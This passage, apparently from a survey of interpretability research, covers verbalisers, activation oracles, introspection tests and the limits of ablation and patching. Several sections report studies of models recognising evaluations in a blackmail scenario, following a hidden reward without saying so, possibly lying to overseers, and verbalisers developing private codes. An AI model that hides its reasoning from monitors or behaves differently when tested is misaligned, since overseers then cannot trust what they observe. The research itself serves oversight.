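The method was weakest on biology questions, scoring 0.641 for Qwen and 0.621 for Llama. When Wang and colleagues trained the detector on one of four datasets and applied it unchanged to another, it kept 88 to 90% of its accuracy. This makes it less likely that the detector merely learned the subject matter of one dataset.

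The advantage over an ordinary probe is the most useful result, because both methods learned from labels and used activations. It suggests that following the words across layers and over time provides information that a single activation does not contain. The comparison with the text judges is much less informative, because the judges were two small models with no training on the task, and one did no better than chance.

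The detector also has a basic problem, which is that it mostly measures how one model processes reasoning written by another. Wang and colleagues fed finished chains, most of them written by other models, through Qwen or Llama and recorded the activations. The model reading a chain had access only to the question and the text. In the dataset where the method did best, the labels came from the text as well: every chain had followed a misleading hint, and it counted as faithful if it stated this. A careful person could have made the same judgment by reading the chain.

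## Translating activations into sentences

The Jacobian lens gives lists of words without showing how the words fit together. A verbaliser, a language model trained to describe an activation in sentences, can express much more, for example that a model plans to end a line with "rabbit". But a verbaliser can also write plausible sentences that are unrelated to the activation, so its descriptions are hard to trust.

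### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Nobody has a set of correct descriptions to train a verbaliser on. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic work without such a set. They train one model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The description has the same role as the list of active features in a sparse autoencoder.

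Both models start as copies of the model under study, which itself stays fixed. The researchers run that model on ordinary text and record an activation $h$, scaled to length 1, usually from about two-thirds of the way through the network. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted where one token's vector would normally go. It never receives the text that produced the activation. It writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads $z$ and outputs its estimate of the activation, $R(z)$. Training reduces the average squared error

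$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2 .$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from $\bar h$, and the rebuilt activations lie 0.15 from the originals, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$. Always guessing the average activation gives 0.

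A plain copy of the model writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm-up gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In the main phase, the verbaliser wrote its own descriptions, reinforcement learning made descriptions with low reconstruction error more likely, and the reconstructor trained on the same descriptions. The FVE then rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

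### Why the text could be false or unreadable

The loss does not require descriptions to be true. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "Oklahoma" whenever the activation represented Texas, and "Texas" whenever it represented Oklahoma. The reconstructor could learn the same swap, and the error would be as low as with correct descriptions. The central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* is that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

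The loss doesn't require readable text either. In early experiments without the warm-up, some verbalisers wrote garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. With the warm-up, training starts from a model that writes ordinary prose, and a penalty for moving too far from that model helps keep the text readable. A verbaliser could also lower the loss by copying out the original text. Verbalisers do sometimes quote whole sentences, but their output is limited to fewer than 500 tokens, and many training texts are longer than that.

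Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor didn't depend on exact wording or order. But the Texas-Oklahoma swap would survive all three changes, because "Oklahoma" is the same word in French.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of this kind in small artificial tests. The texts were stories and marketplace scenes generated from templates, so their true content was known. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor came to depend on some false statements. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never been trained on that verbaliser's output, the share of these statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect.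 The false wording had worked as a code that only the original two models shared. This doesn't show that the Claude verbalisers use such codes, but paraphrasing is too weak a test to rule them out.

### Descriptions that led somewhere

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, using Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the activation at the line break before the second line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's real activation at the line break. One result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

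The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the edited one had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a verbaliser trained at a better layer. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might simply have made the model more likely to write that word.

Another experiment partly avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one, such as 42, without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised. Adding the resulting difference at a single token increased odd answers more than adding a random vector did. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not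 reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The most convincing case involves an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language, for reasons nobody understood. In one conversation it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. But the descriptions of its activations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions also mentioned the right language well before the reply, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

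This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faint cues. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language, and they later found such examples. The descriptions could be useful here without being accurate in every detail, because the researchers could check the resulting explanation against the training data.

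### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

Anthropic also uses verbalisers to look for evaluation awareness, which occurs when a model represents that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. In the blackmail scenario, one description of Opus 4.6's activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", but the model's own reasoning contained no such suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The figure was 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and under 1% for real conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on them.

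These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted. They chose 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model flagged any of the 50 descriptions. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of being flagged, 26% of transcripts would count. So the 26% doesn't mean Claude spends a quarter of its time on the benchmark suspecting a test, or that it is 26% sure of being in one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the figures are useful only for comparisons.

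There is no record of what Claude believed to compare the descriptions with. The researchers instead made three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the measure moved the same way:

- They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested. Among 50 real coding sessions, the measure flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.
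- They added or subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, which they had obtained by comparing activations on a prompt that announced a test with those on a similar prompt that didn't. The measure rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

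The first and third checks changed the text as well as the model's likely beliefs, so a verbaliser that only recognised benchmark-like text would pass both. The second check is better here because the prompts stayed the same. It shows that the verbaliser can detect a representation of being tested when researchers add one, which is good evidence that the measure tracks something real. It is weaker evidence that the same representation was present in the 26%.

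The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it was being tested, apparently because few of the 50 random tokens fell near the sentence where the model wrote this. Even descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out two problems with asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. The question could prompt the model to work out something it hadn't considered at the time, and a deceptive model could lie.

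### Invented details

The verbaliser's descriptions often include things that aren't in the text. For the carrot couplet, one description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. Claims about the text are easy to check against the prompt, but there is no such check for the same verbaliser's claims about what the model was thinking.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew some rules of thumb from the errors they could check. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names, quotations and other specifics. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description wrongly named a particular chronicle. A claim that recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens is more likely to be true than one that appears once. Deleting true claims harms the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but this is a poor way to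 check a single claim.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the four verbalisers that Anthropic released for open-weight models. Between 76% and 93% of claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave it as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The descriptions were still informative enough that a language model that read only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

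The 76 to 93% range overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation. A correct report that the model was planning to write "rabbit" would apparently count as unsupported, because the plan isn't in the text. But this doesn't explain the three wrong names.

It is unclear whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained three verbalisers of their own, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They suggest that the reward is partly to blame, since the lowest possible average error for a description $z$ is

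$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert ,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that correctly narrows this to east or west is informative, but the average of the two directions is still zero, so the error stays at 2 and the verbaliser gains nothing. Lek and colleagues instead rewarded descriptions that helped a model remove noise from a blurred copy of the activation. This limited the growth in unsupported claims while keeping most of the gain in usefulness.

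Dingeto tested individual claims in one of the released verbalisers by changing each to a false alternative. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the reconstruction. This is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the text had little effect on the reconstruction, but hiding the content words made it much worse, so the reconstruction seems to depend on the gist. This fits the advice to trust themes over details.

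Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded accuracy directly, using a language model to check the verbaliser's claims against the text and its likely continuations. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Doing it only for a short final phase made the claims substantially more accurate with little loss of detail.

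They also found that a lower reconstruction error doesn't always make a verbaliser more useful. All their scores improved in the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became worse at mentioning how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even though the reconstructions kept getting better. Such information may take up space that the verbaliser can better use for something else.

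### Questions with known answers

An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples whose correct answers were known from the text that produced the activations. Some examples were questions about an assistant's hidden instructions, such as what tone it had been told to use. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In most, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the passage the activations came from.

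The question contains one placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $x$, scaled to the same length:

$$x' = x + \lVert x\rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} .$$

Training takes fairly little compute. An oracle for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 took 90 GPU-hours, while the main phase of training a natural language autoencoder for the much smaller Gemma 3 27B used 16 GPUs for a day and a half. The oracles could answer kinds of questions that weren't in their training data, and they did well on models trained to keep a secret.

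The oracles' answers are less reliable than this suggests. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train them to express uncertainty, so they often give a definite answer when they are guessing. The question can also suggest an answer. In the Russian case, an oracle could have said yes when asked whether the model thought the user was Russian, because that sounded plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a verbaliser that mentions Russian unprompted. When they trained their own oracles, simple rewording of a question shifted scores by up to ten percentage points.

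### Whose knowledge is it?

A verbaliser might recover the input text from the activation and then answer from its own general knowledge, so its answer could be right without revealing anything about the model under study. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility on forerunners of activation oracles. The paper defines privileged information as information that someone could get from a model's internals but not by prompting it.

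Li and colleagues first used an existing test of facts such as the currency of a country named in the text. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% when trained to read activations, and so did an ordinary copy that received only the text. With Ministral 8B, the text-only copy averaged 68% and the one trained to read activations averaged 61%. Li and colleagues then trained another model to rebuild the text from the activations. On most of the questions, answering from this imperfect reconstruction was about as accurate as reading the activations directly.

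To separate what the two models had learned, the researchers invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained only the model under study on these facts. If the verbaliser could read what that model had learned, it should have been able to name a person's favourite food from activations on a prompt that mentioned the person. When the invented facts matched stereotypes about the names, the verbaliser got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 8% or less on every type of question, and its answers fitted the original stereotypes better than the facts the model had learned. It got nothing right when the countries and foods were made up.

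In a more troubling reverse experiment, Li and colleagues taught the made-up facts to the verbaliser but not to the model under study. The verbaliser's answers matched these facts between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of the matches were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers. But the verbaliser could not have read any of them from the other model, which had never learned the facts.

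Karvonen and colleagues partly answered this by repeating the shuffled version with their own invented people. Their oracles for open-weight models named the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. Neither the input nor the oracles' training contained these facts, so the oracles must have got some information from the activations. The information may also have been hard to find, since even ordinary linear probes averaged only 25% in one of Li and colleagues' tests.

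*Current activation oracles are hard to use* tests the released oracles on less artificial problems. One test used 54 short phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that Qwen3 32B had written both when a problem was complete and when it lacked a necessary number. Given the activations from both cases, the oracle gave the same verdict for 53 of the 54 phrases. Another test covered topics on which Qwen withholds facts it has learned, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. On some of these, the oracle revealed more without activations than with them. It was built from Qwen, so it had already learned the facts, and its training had apparently loosened the censorship.

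The oracle did better when researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to the model. It detected the change while the model's text still looked normal to a reader. This is evidence of a signal that wasn't visible in the text, but the case was easy because the oracle's training data included assistants told to talk like pirates.

Bazzani and Mossing found stronger evidence for verbalisers. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, and an essayist's native language. They gave it either the text or only a verbaliser's descriptions of a few activations from that text. Qwen did better with the descriptions for nearly all of the 32 ways of asking. This is hard to explain if a verbaliser merely recovers the text.

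It's not entirely clear whose knowledge the descriptions contain. Before the main training, the verbaliser learned to imitate summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model that had read the original texts, and it may have picked up some of Sonnet's skill at noticing things in them. Claude Opus 4.8 also did much better than Qwen from the text alone. So although the descriptions revealed information that Qwen couldn't report, a stronger model could have found it in the text.

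*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., August 2026) tested whether any of these tools help to explain ordinary behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that generated random numbers. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected many such cases and had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

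The tools' descriptions usually included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoders' output described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A description of one activation can list what is present without showing what the model uses. Probes and word lists have the same limit.

### Can a model describe its own activations?

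Verbalisers are separate models with special training. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether an ordinary model can report on its own activations. A model could give plausible answers by imitating how people write about their thoughts, so Lindsey put a known concept into the activations and checked whether the model reported it.

To get a direction for "dust", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activation for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the direction to its activations while it answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, named it correctly and wrote coherently. The report had to come first because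 a model could otherwise write "dust" and infer from the out-of-place word that something had been injected.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. With nothing injected, it and the other released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials, though the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Injecting concepts did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so it wasn't simply becoming more agreeable. Post-training seems to matter a great deal. Models with only pretraining did no better than chance overall. They raised many false alarms, as did some versions trained to avoid refusals.

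Most trials failed. The model often didn't notice weak injections, and strong ones took over its reply. In one case, the injected concept was the ocean, and the model denied detecting anything but added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Even in successful trials, researchers can check only whether the model detected the injection and named the right concept. The model also described how the thought felt, and Lindsey warns that it may have made these details up.

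Asking a model whether a thought was injected, yes or no, is a stricter test than asking what it is thinking about. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the sport Claude Sonnet 4.5 had in mind, its answer could have changed simply because the new word had become more likely. To report that a thought was injected, a model seems to need some internal sign that the thought is out of place. Lindsey did not find such a sign directly, and a narrow mechanism for detecting anomalies might be enough to produce these reports.

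Another experiment tested whether a model uses its earlier activations without being asked to introspect. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to begin a reply with an irrelevant word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" direction to its activations from before the reply, it more often said the word was intentional and gave a reason for it. The text was the same both times, so the answer must have depended partly on the activations, but the manipulation had also led the model to falsely claim that it had intended the word.

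## Testing whether a reading is true of the network

Feature labels, decoded words and verbalisers' sentences are all claims about what an activation represents. Researchers test such claims by removing the representation, adding to it or replacing it with one from another run. These tests support different conclusions, and each can give misleading results.

### Removing, adding and replacing

Ablation means removing something from the network while it runs. To remove a direction $v$ of length 1 from an activation $h$, the researcher subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along it:

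$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v .$$

If removing the Texas direction on the Dallas prompt makes "Austin" much less likely, the direction was necessary for that answer, provided the removal did no other damage. Removing something by setting it to zero often does other damage. For example, if a neuron's strength is always between 4 and 6, later layers have never received a zero from it and may respond in strange ways. Replacing its strength with the average, 5, removes the information it carried about the prompt and stays within the usual range.

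Steering adds a direction at a chosen strength: $h' = h + \alpha v$. If adding the Texas direction to a prompt about Atlanta makes "Austin" more likely, the direction can influence the answer. This effect doesn't show that the network normally uses the direction, especially if it requires a large $\alpha$.

Patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation inserted. If the model now answers "Paris", the inserted activation was enough to change the answer, given everything else in the second run.

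A researcher can also patch a single direction. If $h_A$ comes from the Eiffel Tower run and $h_B$ from the Colosseum run, the patched activation is

$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v .$$

It has the first run's strength along $v$ and is otherwise the same as in the second run. The earlier swaps of Texas for California and spiders for ants were variants of this intervention.

### When removing either part changes nothing

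Suppose two attention heads each add 1 to a signal for Texas, and later layers produce "Austin" whenever the signal is at least 1. Removing either head lowers the signal from 2 to 1, and the answer stays the same. Someone who tests the heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters, though together they are the only source of the signal.

If "Austin" instead requires a signal of 2, removing either head changes the answer, but restoring one head's output to a run that lacks both doesn't change the answer.

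| Test | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one head from a run with both | No change | "Austin" disappears |
| Restore one head to a run with neither | "Austin" appears | No change |

Researchers therefore need both tests, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) also recommends. Even then, they can't try every combination of components, because a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

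Networks can also compensate when components are removed. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which backup attention heads took over when researchers removed the heads that normally did a task. Such an ablation makes the removed heads look unimportant, even though they do the task in an ordinary run. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component did nothing.

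### Waking a dormant path

Patching can produce the opposite error. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that receives a number $x$, computes three hidden numbers $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x .$$

The first hidden number has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so the output depends only on the third.

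An input of 1 gives the hidden numbers $(1, 0, 1)$, and an input of 5 gives $(5, 0, 5)$. The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ combines the first two hidden numbers. Patching along $v$ from the second run into the first adds $(2, 2, 0)$ and gives $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$.

The same thing would happen if $v$ carried the input to the output, but $v$ doesn't do this in ordinary runs. The two runs differ along $v$ only because the first number differs, and that number has no effect. The patch turned this difference into a change in the second number, which activated a normally dormant path.

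Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an old language model. The model had to complete sentences. One, for example, mentions Mary and John going to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". Earlier research had traced how attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, which lets the model choose "Mary", and had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched that MLP for a direction that would change the answer when they patched in its value from a sentence with the first two names swapped.

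The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's log-odds for the correct name over the wrong one. At 100% the two names would be equally likely, and above 100% the wrong name would be more likely.

| Patched part | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the layer's output | 13.5% |
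| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it had a large opposite effect. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix ignores. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect under the corresponding check (127.5%), and other experiments supported its role.

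An MLP has a lot of room for this error. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on its output. Alternatively, the MLP might really contain two representations of the name order that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their results suggest it would have to happen in every MLP that lies between two components that pass on a feature.

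Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same check to the third hidden number in the tiny network, which alone produces the output. Removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along this raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction seems to fail the check.

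That result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Scaling it up to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did, gives an output of 5, but then the direction that activates the dormant path also passes the check. The check can't distinguish the two directions in a network this simple, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects the output.

Wu and colleagues also note that patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that consistently shifts the log-odds halfway is important. The comparison with the whole layer seems more informative than either figure. If replacing the layer's entire activation doesn't change the answer as predicted, the effect of one direction inside it is poor evidence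 that the layer normally carries that information.

### Activations that never occur

No input to the tiny network can produce the patched activation $(3, 2, 1)$, because the first and third numbers are always equal and the second is always zero. The network's response to it shows what the weights could do, but not what they do in ordinary use.

Interventions on language models carry the same risk. Even if each value is within its usual range, the model may never produce that combination of values on its own. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP patch made the layer's output differ strongly between the two name orders, in the opposite direction from the original difference. Steering at high strength can be even cruder. When Lindsey injected concepts into Claude at the highest strengths, they took over its replies.

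Researchers can reduce the risk by patching in values from real runs, using the smallest change that has an effect, and checking whether the altered activation resembles ordinary ones. These steps don't guarantee that the network is computing in its usual way.

### What to compare the effect with

Suppose removing a Texas direction from an activation lowers the probability of "Austin" from 80% to 30%. Damaging the activation in some other way might have done the same, so the researcher should also make changes of equal size along random directions. If these lower the probability only to 75% on average, most of the drop is specific to the Texas direction.

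A random direction is a fairly weak control because it barely overlaps with anything the later layers use. A stricter control is to remove, at the same strength, an unrelated feature that the model does use, such as one for basketball. If this lowers the probability to 50%, much of the original effect may have come from general disruption.

Researchers often try many features, layers and strengths before settling on the combination with the largest effect. Some of that effect will be luck. If 10,000 features had no effect, testing them at the usual 5% significance level would still produce about 500 false positives. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect again on prompts they didn't use to choose the combination.

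*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) uses an unusually full set of controls. It applies sparse autoencoders to a network that analyses particle collisions, and compares their features with known physical quantities. The researchers repeat this procedure on an untrained copy of the network and on shuffled real activations. They shuffle each number separately across particles, which preserves its range but destroys its relationship to the others. They also remove all the features linked to one physical quantity, and compare the effect with that of removing random groups matched for size. They check that features reappear when they retrain the autoencoder, and correct for the number of tests. They left one method out of their results because it failed a symmetry check.

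A control network can also be one that had no reason to learn the feature. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs. A watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, equally often on both in a second, and on neither in a third. Five popular methods for highlighting important pixels all emphasised the watermark in test images, whichever training set the classifier had learned from. Because the methods highlighted the watermark even for classifiers that had no reason to learn it, the highlighting was not evidence that the first classifier relied on it. These methods explain inputs, but explanations of internal features need the same kind of check.

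### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with others trained on copies of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the labels to judge where the features were active. In many settings, and especially in the larger models, the labels worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

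A random network hasn't learned any concepts, but it still passes on information about which token it received. Suppose a token's vector is a sum of a few features, $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists their strengths and $D$ their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same strengths along different directions, so an autoencoder can still find the features. In the random networks, features typically responded to one or a few tokens, such as "small" or "trainers", which made them easy to label correctly.

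In the later layers of the trained networks, features responded to a wider variety of tokens than in the untrained ones, and some of these broader features also had accurate labels. The average label score did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a good average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have learned something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

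*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did the reverse, keeping the trained network (mainly Gemma 2 2B) and making part of the autoencoder random. The table compares these partly random autoencoders with fully trained ones.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
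| Editing one fact and leaving others intact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These near-ties are a little less damning than they look. Most of the closest matches came from a version whose feature directions started out random but could move during training, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature. Moving it to the 0.8 limit can raise that to about 0.6, so the constraint leaves a lot of room for learning.

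When the researchers froze the directions completely, the explained variance dropped to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. But in one setting, these autoencoders scored 0.70 at detecting a concept with a single feature, the same as fully trained ones. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

Some tests are better for distinguishing trained systems from random ones. The 2026 review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that autoencoders with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones when researchers used a few features to control how a model completes the sentence about Mary and John. But on another test, which measures whether removing one concept's features leaves other concepts intact, a random language model scored higher than a trained one.

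Another check is to train the autoencoder again and see whether the same features appear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but some features reappeared nearly every time and others almost never. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features were active less often. The unstable features were more often about spelling fragments and punctuation.

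An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. The unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of activation space but divided it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues compare this to choosing different axes for the same plane. A researcher might then justifiably say that the region matters, but not that any one of its features is a unit the network uses.

### When several explanations fit

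Even a result that passes all these controls may be compatible with more than one account of the computation. Researchers can formally test such accounts using causal abstraction. They write a simple algorithm and look for a mapping between its variables and the network's activations. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether both give the same output. The share of changes for which the outputs match is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

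Suppose a network holds three numbers, $(a, b, c)$, and adds them all in one step. One proposed algorithm first computes $a + b$ and then adds $c$. To test it on 1, 2 and 3, we take a value of 9 for $a + b$ from another run and patch it in along the direction that combines the first two numbers. The activation becomes $(4, 5, 3)$ and the output is 12, which matches the algorithm's prediction of $9 + 3 = 12$.

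An alternative algorithm first computes $b + c$. If we patch in a value of 11 for that sum, the activation becomes $(1, 5, 6)$ and the output is again 12, which matches the output of this algorithm. Both algorithms pass every test of this kind, though the network computes neither partial sum as an intermediate step.

This is a problem of identifiability, or whether the evidence can single out one explanation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites Méloux and colleagues (2025) as showing that many algorithms can fit the same network. It also proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm for its task if the mapping between them can be as complicated as the researcher likes. Roughly, the activations must still distinguish every input, and the later layers must be able to produce every output. A sufficiently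 flexible mapping can then identify the network's input, calculate the algorithm's answer, and choose an activation that produces it. Like an overly powerful probe, such a mapping can itself do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Their experiments support this. On the task about Mary and John, flexible mappings reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy for language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. In a separate test on small networks, the first layer matched the proposed algorithm best under the original method, but this pattern disappeared with more flexible mappings.

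Most researchers avoid the worst of this problem by allowing only linear mappings. This is reasonable if networks represent information along directions, but there is evidence that they don't always. Linear mappings also don't guarantee a unique answer, since the two addition algorithms both used them. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, but they found that simpler mappings became enough for a perfect score as training progressed. This suggests that a mapping should count as evidence only if equally flexible mappings do clearly worse on an untrained copy of the network.

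### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues reply that researchers can accept having no unique explanation if they claim only what all the remaining explanations share. In the addition example, researchers could claim only that the output is the sum of the three numbers. Further experiments can rule out some of these explanations. If the network stored $a + b$ at a position before it had read $c$, and changing that value changed the answer, the algorithm that starts with $b + c$ would no longer fit.

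They sort evidence into levels, using a model's refusals of harmful requests as an example:

| Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be decoded at this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often it refuses | They influence refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
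| A particular change would have made it refuse a particular prompt | The change would have worked in that run | It would work on other prompts |

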